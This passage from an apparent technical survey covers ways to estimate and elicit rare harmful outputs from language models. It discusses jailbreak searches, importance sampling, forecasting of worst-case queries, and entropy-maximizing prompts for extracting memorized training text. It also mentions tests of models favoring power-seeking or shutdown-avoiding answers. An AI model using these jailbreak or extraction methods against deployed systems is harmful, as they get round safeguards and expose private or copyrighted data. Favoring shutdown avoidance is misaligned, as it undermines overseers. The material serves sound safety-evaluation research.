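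Kapoor and colleagues emphasize that the two searches found partly different jailbreaks, so running both succeeded more often than running either alone. But running both also takes twice as many tries, which makes it the kind of unequal comparison Chouldechova and colleagues warn about. Two judge-guided searches with different random seeds would also find partly different jailbreaks. If the two searches had succeeded independently, at least one would have succeeded on DeepSeek about 90% of the time, more than the 81.7% in the experiment. Without a test of two searches that use the same signal, it isn't clear that harmful mass adds anything a second attempt would not.

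Mass-guided search also takes more computation per prompt. Ordinary TAP needs one reply and one rating for each prompt, while a full tree needs next-token probabilities for up to 255 partial replies and the judge's verdict on up to 256 leaves. The actual computation is usually lower, because the partial replies are short and the tree is smaller wherever one token has nearly all the probability. Still, a judge-guided search could probably try many more prompts with the same computation, so the experiment favored mass-guided search by giving both searches the same number of prompts.

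### The jailbreak oracle

A tester can look for one complete harmful reply that isn't too improbable, instead of adding up the probability of all harmful openings. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) calls this the jailbreak oracle problem. Given a model, a prompt, a decoding rule and a judge, the problem is to determine whether the model can produce a reply that has a probability above a threshold and that the judge counts as a jailbreak.

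A fixed threshold wouldn't work because long replies always have tiny probabilities. The threshold for a reply of n tokens is therefore relative:

$$\tau(n)=\varepsilon\cdot \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Pr(r_{1:n})\bigr]$$

The expectation is the average probability of the first n tokens of an ordinary reply, which Lin and colleagues estimated from harmless prompts. The tester chooses ε, which was usually 10⁻⁴. With that value, if the first 50 tokens of ordinary replies have an average probability of 10⁻⁸, a harmful reply of 50 tokens needs a probability of at least 10⁻¹² to qualify.

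Lin and colleagues describe ε = 10⁻⁴ as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations. This is misleading, because the threshold is one ten-thousandth of a probability that is itself usually tiny. The particular reply in the example might appear once in a trillion generations, although the model may also produce many other harmful replies.

The search program BOA first samples ten replies in the ordinary way. If none is a jailbreak, it builds a tree of partial replies and expands the most promising one first. To decide how promising a partial reply is, BOA completes it in several ways and has a judge score the results. It chooses the first 20 tokens at random, giving every permitted token the same chance, and then follows the model's probabilities. The random choice keeps it from repeating the model's most likely openings, which are usually refusals, and following the model's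 probabilities afterwards keeps the text coherent. BOA discards partial replies whose probability drops below the threshold.

Lin and colleagues gave BOA ten minutes for each of 128 harmful requests. They compared it with plain sampling and with beam search, which keeps only the most likely partial replies at each step. Both baselines could process as many tokens as BOA.

| Model | Plain sampling | Beam search | BOA |
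|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 84.4% | 95.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 14.1% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 32.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1% | 11.7% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 3.1% | 7.8% |

BOA found jailbreaks for more requests than the baselines on every model, which is fairly strong evidence for BOA because the baselines had the same token budget. Across all eight models, BOA succeeded on 47 more requests than plain sampling, but the gains were uneven, with 25 of the 47 on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.

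### What a failed search leaves open

Anyone can verify a reply that BOA finds by reading it to check that it is harmful and computing its probability with a single pass through the model. Someone needs to read the replies because BOA evaluated thousands of candidates per request, 9,726 on average in one test, and even a rarely mistaken judge could wrongly accept one. If a judge wrongly accepts one candidate in 10,000 and its errors are independent, it will make at least one such error in 62% of searches of that size. Lin and colleagues also chose the judge that led to the most discoveries, which would favor a lenient judge.

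A failed search proves much less, because it has usually run out of time. On Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found a jailbreak for 24.2% of requests and timed out on 69.5%. It finished searching without finding one on only about 6%, or eight requests. On Llama 3.1 70B, it timed out on 41.4%.

Even a complete search only rules out individual replies with probabilities above the threshold. Suppose a model can word a harmful answer in a million ways, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹. If the threshold is 10⁻⁸, a complete search finds none of them, yet the model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand replies. Bounded continuation analysis would count such replies together if they shared a few likely openings, but it can't show what the complete answers contain.

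The result also depends on the decoding rule. By default, Llama 3.1 8B samples from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches 90%, which often excludes everything except a refusal. When Lin and colleagues had it sample from a fixed number of tokens at each step (5, 10 or 20), BOA found jailbreaks for over 90% of requests. A model that looks safe with the default rule can therefore be unsafe with another. A model defended with latent adversarial training, which perturbs internal activations during training, was more robust. BOA found no jailbreaks for it with the default rule and succeeded on only 2.3% of requests with five tokens per step.

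### Whether unlikely continuations are a good place to look

Lin and colleagues varied ε on Llama 3.1 8B to measure how many jailbreaks are in unlikely replies. With ε = 1, which requires a harmful reply to be at least as probable as an average ordinary one, BOA found jailbreaks for 12.5% of requests. The rate rose to 24.2% at 10⁻⁴ and 31.3% at 10⁻⁸. So more than half of the requests that BOA broke at the loosest setting required a reply less likely than average. Beam search, which searches only the most likely replies, did no better overall than plain sampling.

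Low probability alone is a poor guide, since most improbable text is nonsense. Beyer and colleagues sampled 1,000 replies per request from Llama 3.1 8B at different temperatures. Success peaked near a temperature of 1 and dropped sharply above it as the replies became incoherent. The best replies to search for seem to have an unlikely opening and a likely continuation, which fits the evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. BOA searches for this combination, although its experiments don't show how much of its advantage comes from the random openings and how much from the judge's scores.

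How much an unlikely jailbreak matters depends on who is using the model. A person who asks once will almost never see a harmful reply that begins with an improbable token. But someone who runs an open-weight model can set that first token themselves, and then the rest of the harmful answer may be quite likely.

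## Estimating harmful outputs too rare to sample

A search can prove that a model can produce a harmful reply, but a developer also needs to know how often it will. If a service answers a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures every day. Plain sampling can hardly measure such a rate, since ruling it out with 95% confidence takes about three million replies without a harmful one. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, describes the same difficulty for models that almost always answer correctly. The difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability matters a great deal in use, but estimating reliability that tightly takes a prohibitive number of replies.

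### Rare inputs and rare replies

A model's overall failure rate depends on which inputs x it receives and on which replies y it gives to each:

$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_x D(x)\sum_{y\ \text{harmful}}p(y\mid x)$$

A harmful-reply rate of one in a million could mean that one in a million of the prompts users send always gets a harmful reply, or that every prompt gets one once in a million replies. In the first case, the tester has to find the rare prompts, but a single reply to each is then enough. In the second, any prompt will do, but the tester needs millions of replies to it.

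Researchers have mostly studied these questions separately. Wu and Hilton (2024) had the model always output its most probable token, so only the input varied. Other researchers fix the prompt and estimate how often sampled replies to it are harmful. Many methods for both questions use importance sampling.

### Importance sampling

Let h(y) be 1 if a reply y is harmful and 0 otherwise. The tester wants the target model's probability of a harmful reply but samples from another distribution q, the proposal, which produces harmful replies much more often. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) gives

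$$P(\text{harm})=\sum_y p(y)\,h(y)=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)\right]$$

The tester samples from the proposal, gives each harmful reply the weight p(y)/q(y), counts harmless replies as zero, and averages the results. The proposal must be able to produce every harmful reply that the target can. The propensity bound uses the same identity.

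Suppose a target model can give only two harmful replies, A and B, whose probabilities add up to 1 in 10,000. The table compares two proposals.

| Reply | Target | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.4999 | 0.00004 |
| B (harmful) | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.8 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | – |

With the good proposal, about 50 of 100 samples are harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, which is correct. Its typical error is about 10%. Plain sampling from the target would need about a million replies to be as precise.

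The poor proposal produces just as many harmful replies, but they are nearly all A. In 99% of attempts, 100 samples contain no B, and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. In the remaining 1%, a single B raises the estimate to about 80 times the true value. The average over many attempts is still correct, but a tester who makes one attempt will probably get a figure that is too low, with no sign in the samples that anything is missing.

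A perfect proposal would generate only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the target. Every weight would then equal the probability the tester is looking for, and one sample would be enough. Building such a proposal requires already knowing that probability, so researchers use approximations. These must be close, because the weight of a long reply is a product over all its tokens. If the proposal's probabilities are 10% too low at each of 200 tokens, the weight grows by a factor of more than a billion.

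### Rare outputs across many inputs

Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input would make a particular, very unlikely token the model's most probable next token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial types of input, including random English tokens and strings of hexadecimal characters. To check the estimates, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs.

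Two of the methods search for inputs that trigger the target token, then use importance sampling to correct for the bias this search introduces. One draws the token at each position independently, using the gradient to favor tokens likely to trigger the target. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, mostly accepting changes that raise the target token's score. Both need white-box access. They also need the exact probability of each input to compute the importance weights, and this is available here only because the inputs are artificial.

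The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs that don't trigger the token. The simpler one measures how far the target token's logit is below the highest logit, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and calculates how often the gap would reach zero. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits the model's internal activation for each input into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token and the other the remainder. It then combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 inputs, this yields about 4.3 billion artificial activations, the same as the number of inputs in the reference run, and QLD calculates how many of them would produce the token.

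QLD assumes the two parts are independent. It first rescales the activations so that their components are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still tend to be extreme at the same time.

Importance sampling and extrapolation from activations both gave better estimates than plain sampling in Wu and Hilton's tests, and importance sampling did best. *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, a set of slides on this work, notes that importance sampling has to find explicit inputs that trigger the behavior, so it locates failures as well as estimating their rate. The slides call extrapolation from activations "non-constructive" because it estimates the rate without producing an example.

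### Adversarial training as a special case

This difference matters for training. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs on which a model fails and train it to do better on them. Wu and Hilton argue that this is a special case of minimizing an estimated failure probability. With importance sampling, the estimate for a model with weights θ is

$$\hat P(\theta)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{D(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f_\theta(x_i),\qquad x_i\sim q$$

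where f is a score for how badly the model fails on an input and q is a search that favors failures. To reduce this estimate, a developer has to find failing inputs and adjust the weights so that the model handles them better. That is adversarial training, apart from the factor D/q, which gives more weight to inputs that are likely to occur.

Any other estimator could replace importance sampling. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a long random password. No search is likely to find the password, so the importance sampling estimate is zero and there is nothing to train on. An estimate based on activations might be above zero even though nobody has found the password, and training could then reduce it. This example does not show that any existing method is accurate enough to do this.

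### A second look at the same benchmark

Input search's advantage did not hold up well in a later test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models and types of input, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. For the rarest tokens, both input searches often failed to find any triggering input and estimated the probability as exactly zero.

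The original scoring had hidden how serious this was. It used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability q and an estimate p is

$$\frac{q}{p}-\ln\frac{q}{p}-1$$

An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton passed each method's estimates x through a curve ax^c + b, fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. This turns a zero into b, a sensible estimate that comes from the fit rather than the method. A tester who doesn't know the true probabilities couldn't make this correction.

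Parulekar and Liu replaced the loss with one that stays finite at zero:

$$B(q\mid p)=\int_q^p \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant ε limits the penalty for an estimate of zero. The exponent α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. Underestimates and overestimates count about equally at α = 1.5, and α = 2 with ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The same work also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD that had made the method look worse than it was.

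The GA-AMLS estimator uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and keeps the 40% closest to producing the target token, which sets a cutoff. It copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again, then moves each copy at random, rejecting moves that fall below the cutoff and favoring activations that are plausible for ordinary inputs. Then it raises the cutoff and repeats. The estimate is the product of the survival rates, so reaching one in a billion takes about 23 rounds (0.4²³ ≈ 7 in 10 billion).

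These are the average losses at α = 1.5, where lower is better:

| Model | Random-walk search | Independent-token search | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 455.9 | 225.3 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| 2 layers | 453.0 | 443.0 | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| 4 layers | 380.2 | 706.7 | 47.0 | 27.6 |

The losses of the two searches depend heavily on ε, but QLD had a lower average loss than both on every model. At α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more, QLD also had a lower loss than GA-AMLS on all three models, with 7.9 against 670 on the smallest. QLD usually overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens, so it rarely incurs the largest penalties. GA-AMLS is closer to the true values on average, but its errors vary more from token to token and include some severe underestimates.

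Those underestimates seem to come from its assumption about which activations are plausible. In a test on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, 8% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low. When Parulekar and Liu instead assumed a bell curve, which makes extreme activations much rarer, the figure rose to 92%.

The reference values are also uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives the reference a standard error of 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable tokens, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5. GA-AMLS also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per token.

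Neither QLD nor GA-AMLS locates failures, and an extreme activation that GA-AMLS finds may not correspond to any possible text. Both methods need white-box access. All the evidence comes from estimating the probability of single tokens in models with at most four layers, a task far removed from estimating how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

### Forecasting the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with full-size chatbots and realistic prompts. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled reply shows a particular behavior. Most queries have a tiny elicitation probability, and much of the risk comes from the few queries where it is highest. They aim to measure elicitation probabilities on a small set of test queries and use them to forecast the highest one in a much larger set from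 the same source.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in large samples. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

This stretches probabilities, which can't exceed 1, onto a scale without limits. Probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99 become scores of −1.5, 0.4 and 4.6. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent scores follows one of only three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of exceeding a high score x is

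$$1-\exp\!\bigl(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\bigr)\approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$$

Each further step up the scale therefore reduces the share of queries above it by the same factor, and the logarithm of that share is a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a. If Q_ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, and Q_p(n) the corresponding probability, then

$$\ln\frac1n=a\,Q_\psi(n)+b \quad\Rightarrow\quad -\ln Q_p(n)=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

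Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger n.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.000006 and one in 1,000 has one above 0.0025. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 12 and 6, so the logarithm halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will have a probability above e⁻³, or 5%, and one in 100,000 will have one above e^(−1.5), or 22%. A test of 1,000 queries in which the model almost never misbehaved would therefore predict that a query exists that elicits the harmful output about one time in five.

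The choice of the Gumbel distribution is the weak point in the reasoning. The theory allows two other types, and Jones and colleagues choose Gumbel mainly by analogy with training. A model's average loss falls as a power law as training continues, and choosing the riskiest of a growing number of queries is also a form of optimization. The straight line is therefore best treated as an empirical pattern.

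### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments tested two Claude models and the base models behind them on requests for dangerous information about ten chemicals and nine biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each chemical or topic. In most tests, the elicitation probability was the probability that the target would output one fixed sentence containing the information, which takes a single pass to compute. Jones and colleagues used as few as 100 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000, up to 900 times more than they had tested. They compared their method, which uses only the highest scores, with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all of them.

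| Quantity | Average error, Gumbel method | Average error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of about 50 | Factor of about 230 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | Factor of about 6 | Factor of about 4,500 |
| Probability of at least one harmful reply | Factor of about 20 | Factor of about 330 |

(The factors come from average errors in powers of ten. The last row covers forecasts from 1,000 queries for up to 500,000.)

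A factor of 50 is a large error, but the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was under 0.02. With 1,000 test queries instead of 100, the error factor for the highest elicitation probability fell from about 100 to about 20. According to Jones and colleagues, 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average in the table, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The Gumbel method usually erred on the side of caution, underestimating the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

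Across many queries, at least one harmful reply can be likely even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful reply, the probability of at least one is 63%. A tester who looks only for prompts that reliably elicit harmful replies would miss this risk.

One fixed sentence is a poor substitute for all harmful replies, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 replies to each query and counted those containing a key term. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They were much more accurate than in the main tests, but the probabilities were also much higher, which leaves less room for large relative errors. In another experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding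 shutdown under many system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model). When no system prompt in the test set had made the model favor the bad answer, the forecasts of the highest probability were still off by only 0.14 on average.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose whether a tester with a fixed budget should search with many attack prompts from a cheap model or fewer from a model that cost 10 to 100 times as much. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The benefit is modest, and the forecasts guided only the choice of model because they don't predict what the riskiest unseen query will be.

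The fixed-sentence version needs the target's log-probabilities for text it didn't write, which commercial interfaces generally don't return. The repeated-sampling version needs only black-box access, but it requires many more replies.

### Sampling from a less safe model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) present a way to measure a single query's elicitation probability with less computation. They first sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 plain harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and counted the requests that got at least one harmful reply.

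| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors could inflate the second column, as in any search through thousands of replies. But an error rate of one in 50,000 would explain all of Olmo's 17.9%, so the judge's error rate is probably no higher. Most of the differences between models are probably real, unless the judge misclassifies the Llama models' refusals much more often than Olmo's.

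Angell and colleagues avoid drawing 10,000 replies by using importance sampling, with a less safe version of the target as the proposal. They make this version by shifting the target's internal activations as it writes, so that it refuses less often. A stronger shift produces more harmful replies but also moves the proposal further from the target, which makes the importance weights vary more. They reduce this variation by mixing the two models' probabilities and by letting the unaltered target take over after the opening of the reply. Only the opening then affects the weight, because the proposal and the target give every later token the same probability. Switching to the unaltered target suits models whose safety training mostly affects the first few tokens.

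They chose the strength of the shift, the mixture and the switching point automatically, using 10% of the requests. The best settings give the highest probability to harmful replies the target could plausibly write. They then used these settings for every request.

The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needed only 500 samples to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary replies would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful one. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless but leading questions, and it saved the most samples when these behaviors were rarest. It saves somewhat less computation than samples, because each sample needs probabilities from both the proposal and the target.

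The experiments can't confirm the lowest estimates, some of which are as low as 5 in a trillion. A reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears about once in 10,000 samples, so the reference values are unreliable at that level and useless below it. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no harmful reply among the 10,000 samples. An estimate as low as 5 in a trillion could be correct, or the proposal could have missed the target's most likely way of complying, as the poor proposal misses reply B.

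Unlike Jones and colleagues' forecasts, this method finds specific harmful replies, along with their probabilities under the target, and it can compare prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each. The rewording often changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% for the riskiest wording. In ordinary sampling, the wordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful replies sooner. Angell and colleagues suggest using the estimates to steer jailbreak searches but did not test this.

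They did use them to forecast risk on other queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a probability of harm of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

F measured on 30% of the reworded requests predicted the results for the other 70%, the deployment set, well. But this was an easy test, because the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the test set and a random split puts different wordings of the same request in both. The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the worst query in the test set, because F(τ) is 1 above that level. Forecasting beyond it requires an extrapolation like the Gumbel method.

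The method requires white-box access. Angell and colleagues think that other kinds of proposal could work with only the target's output probabilities and the ability to fix the start of a reply. They tested only single exchanges with models that don't reason step by step before answering.

### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also use a less safe variant but avoid importance weights. At every token, they combine the logits of the original model and the variant:

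$$z(\alpha)=\alpha\,z_{\text{original}}+(1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{variant}}$$

At α = 0 the combined model is the variant, which complies with most harmful requests, and at α = 1 it is the original model. The method is to measure how often the combined model complies at values of α where compliance is common enough to observe, then extrapolate to α = 1. The logarithm of the compliance rate was roughly linear in α wherever the rate was below 50%.

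There is a simple reason to expect this. Suppose that one token decides whether the model complies, with only two options. If P(α) is the probability of complying, then

$$\ln\frac{P(\alpha)}{1-P(\alpha)}=\alpha\ln\frac{P(1)}{1-P(1)}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{P(0)}{1-P(0)}$$

For small P, the left side is almost exactly ln P, so the logarithm of the rate is nearly linear in α. If the variant complies half the time and the original one time in a million, the combined model complies about 3% of the time at α = 0.25 and 0.1% at α = 0.5. About thirty replies would then be enough to see compliance at α = 0.25, and extending the line to α = 1 gives an estimate of the original model's rate. Real replies depend on many tokens, so the line is only an approximation.

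Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using harmful requests that the model had never complied with in 100 rollouts (sampled replies). The task was to distinguish requests it complied with at least once in 100,000 rollouts from those it didn't. The method matched the AUROC of plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts and beat importance sampling.

AUROC depends only on ranking, so the test doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate. The comparison with importance sampling is not quite fair to Angell and colleagues, because Pernice and Aranguri sampled from the less safe variant without adjusting it to be closer to the target. Each token from the combined model requires a pass through both models, so the saving in computation is probably closer to 15-fold than 30-fold.

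Extrapolation can fail badly if a model has more than one way of complying. Suppose the variant complies in one way with a probability of 0.5 and in a second way with a probability of 0.001. For the original model, the first probability is 1 in 100 million and the second is 1 in 100,000. At every α where 100 rollouts would reveal any compliance, nearly all of it would be of the first kind. The line would therefore give an estimate of 1 in 100 million, a thousand times below the true rate. Importance sampling with the same variant would have a similar problem, because the second kind would seldom appear in the samples.

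The method ranks prompts by risk but doesn't find the original model's harmful replies, since the replies it collects come from the combined model. It needs the full logits of both models at every step. Developers usually have less safe versions of their own models from earlier in training, but outside testers can generally use the method only on open-weight models. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to a whole testing process, for example to estimate how often an automated multi-turn attack would succeed.

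### Failures missing from the test set

Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. An attacker who adapts to the model's replies breaks this assumption, and so do users who find new uses for the model. Jones and colleagues didn't test either case. They suggest updating the forecasts while a model is in use, so that developers could notice when the riskiest queries start to change.

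A forecast can fail even if the queries keep coming from the same source. Suppose one query in 30,000 is of an unusual kind that nearly always causes a failure. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 97% chance of containing none, in which case its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries and provide no information about the unusual ones. A deployment of 90,000 queries would contain three unusual ones on average and have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

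*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) studies this situation in two experiments. The rare component was a set of attack-optimized prompts in one and unusually dangerous layouts in a simple grid world in the other. The paper proposes fine-tuning the model so that its failures on a small test set predict those in a larger deployment. The fine-tuning made forecasts of the worst failures considerably more accurate, and the model did its main task at least as well as before.

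When a test set is too small to contain the dangerous queries, evaluators can search for them deliberately. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures so rare that no user would ever encounter them, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong kind of prompt.

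## Pushing a model towards high entropy

An attacker can also search without a target output, looking for inputs that raise the entropy of the model's predictions. The search spreads probability over many continuations, in the hope that some of them are failures. It usually needs white-box access because it follows the gradient of the entropy.

High entropy alone is of little use to an attacker. Entropy is highest when every token has the same probability, and text sampled from that distribution is gibberish. The attack is only worthwhile if the model produces something more damaging than gibberish, and does so more often than it would after any other strange input.

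### The entropy spike before memorized text

Language models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word, which may expose personal information or copyrighted work. One way to trigger this is the repetition attack, in which a user asks a model to repeat a single word forever. The model often stops repeating the word after a while and writes other text, occasionally a passage from its training data.

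*Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) looked for a signal that precedes memorized text. The researchers gave 500 repetition prompts to the base version of Llama 2 70B. It stopped repeating the word in 78% of cases, mostly to write meaningless text. When it did produce memorized text, the entropy had been high for several consecutive tokens just before. In the paper's example, a run of high-entropy tokens comes before the words "The Lord is my shepherd".

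The repetition attack provides little support for this pattern. In a later comparison, only one of 500 repetition prompts (0.2%) extracted a memorized passage from the same model. Ko and colleagues therefore measured entropy in two other attacks, averaging it over the five tokens before each memorized passage and over the first five tokens of replies without one. With random tokens as prompts, entropy averaged 6.64 bits before memorized passages and 6.10 bits in the other replies. With an earlier attack that fine-tunes the model, the averages were 7.21 and 3.81 bits.

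After random tokens, the average entropies match a choice among about 100 and 69 equally likely tokens, so entropy is high there whether or not memorized text follows. The difference is much larger for the fine-tuning attack, but the comparison mixes different positions in the reply. A memorized passage often begins where one text ends and another starts, where almost anything could follow, so some of the rise in entropy may just come from starting a new text. A better control would measure entropy before new passages that are not memorized.

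Ko and colleagues call high entropy a necessary step in producing memorized text, though they don't claim it is enough. Averages can't show that it is necessary, since some memorized passages could have appeared without any spike in entropy.

### Searching for prompts with high average entropy

Ko and colleagues then searched for prompts that keep the entropy high throughout. For a prompt S made of L tokens, the objective is

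$$\max_S\ \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} H\bigl(p(\cdot\mid s_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here H is the entropy of the model's prediction for token t, given the tokens before it. The score is the average entropy across the prompt, so a three-token prompt with entropies of 8, 10 and 12 bits scores 10. The search is a version of GCG, the gradient-guided method from targeted attacks, that maximizes this average instead of the probability of a chosen output. The objective covers only the prompt, so the attack relies on the uncertainty carrying over into the reply.

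Ko and colleagues tested each method with 500 prompts and used greedy decoding to generate one reply of up to 512 tokens to each prompt. They then compared the replies with large public collections of training text. A reply counted as verbatim extraction if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched, and they discarded very repetitive matches. The exact training data of the Llama models is unknown, so the count misses any memorized passage that is not in the public collections.

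| Prompts | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition attack | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Repeated end-of-text marker | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Short extracts from Wikipedia | 7.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| 20 random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| Entropy search | 16.0% | 22.2% | 6.0% |

On Llama 2, the search looks about a hundred times better than the repetition attack. Random tokens are a much stronger baseline, but the search still has about twice as many successes (111 against 54). That difference is far too large to be chance, so on base models the entropy objective leads to prompts that extract more text.

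The comparison gives both methods the same number of prompts, but the search uses far more computation. It evaluates up to 256 candidates in each of up to 200 rounds, or up to about 51,000 candidates for one finished prompt. If each candidate has 20 tokens, the model processes about a million tokens, roughly as many as it would to generate 1,900 full-length replies to random prompts. At a success rate of 10.8%, about 200 of those replies would contain memorized text. This estimate favors random prompts, because models process existing text faster than they generate new text, and many of the 200 replies might repeat the same passages. Even so, someone who wants as much memorized text as possible would probably do better with random tokens.

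Averaging over the whole prompt may not be necessary either. Ko and colleagues also tried maximizing only the entropy of the first token after the prompt. Compared with averaging, this extracted verbatim text at almost the same rate from Llama 1 (16.4%), a somewhat lower rate from Llama 2 (18.4%) and a much lower rate from OLMo (2.4%).

The published examples of extracted text are all public text, including encyclopedia entries on the 2010 World Cup and the National Hockey League, a template from a software download site, and a school principal's welcome message. Such text is highly structured and often appears on many web pages. The experiment doesn't show how well the search would find a private passage that occurred only once.

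### Models with safety training

The advantage over random tokens disappeared on the chat version of Llama 2 70B. These are the verbatim rates:

| Llama 2 Chat 70B | Random tokens | Entropy search |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| After additional fine-tuning | 2.4% | 3.0% |

Entropy search alone did no better than random tokens. Extraction increased only after Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the model in a way that weakened its safety training, and it increased almost as much with random tokens. Entropy search then had 15 successes and random tokens had 12, a difference that could easily be chance. When the count also includes passages with up to five mismatched tokens, both methods reach 5.4%.

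The highest rates for chat models call for similar caution. Ko and colleagues report extraction rates of 18.8% for Llama 3 Instruct 70B and 10.6% for Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B, both after fine-tuning. These rates include passages with up to ten mismatches in 50 tokens. Counting only verbatim copies, as the 22.2% rate for Llama 2 does, lowers them to 6.0% and 2.8%. Those rates are still higher than the earlier fine-tuning attack's 1.0% and 0.2%, and a nearly exact copy can also violate privacy or copyright. But Ko and colleagues report no test of random tokens on the fine-tuned versions of these two models, so the entropy search may have contributed little or nothing. An outside attacker might gain more from permission to fine-tune a model than from access to its probabilities.

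### High-entropy tokens in vision-language models

Much of the other work on entropy attacks concerns vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and reply in text. Images suit gradient-guided search because an attacker can change pixel values by tiny amounts, but can only swap one token for another.

In ordinary text, entropy is very uneven. Most tokens are easy to predict, and a few could go several ways. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls these high-entropy positions decision points and cites earlier work in which they act as forks between different lines of reasoning. A simple calculation suggests why an attacker might concentrate on them. To make the second most likely token overtake the first, an attack has to close a gap between their logits of

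$$z_1-z_2=\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

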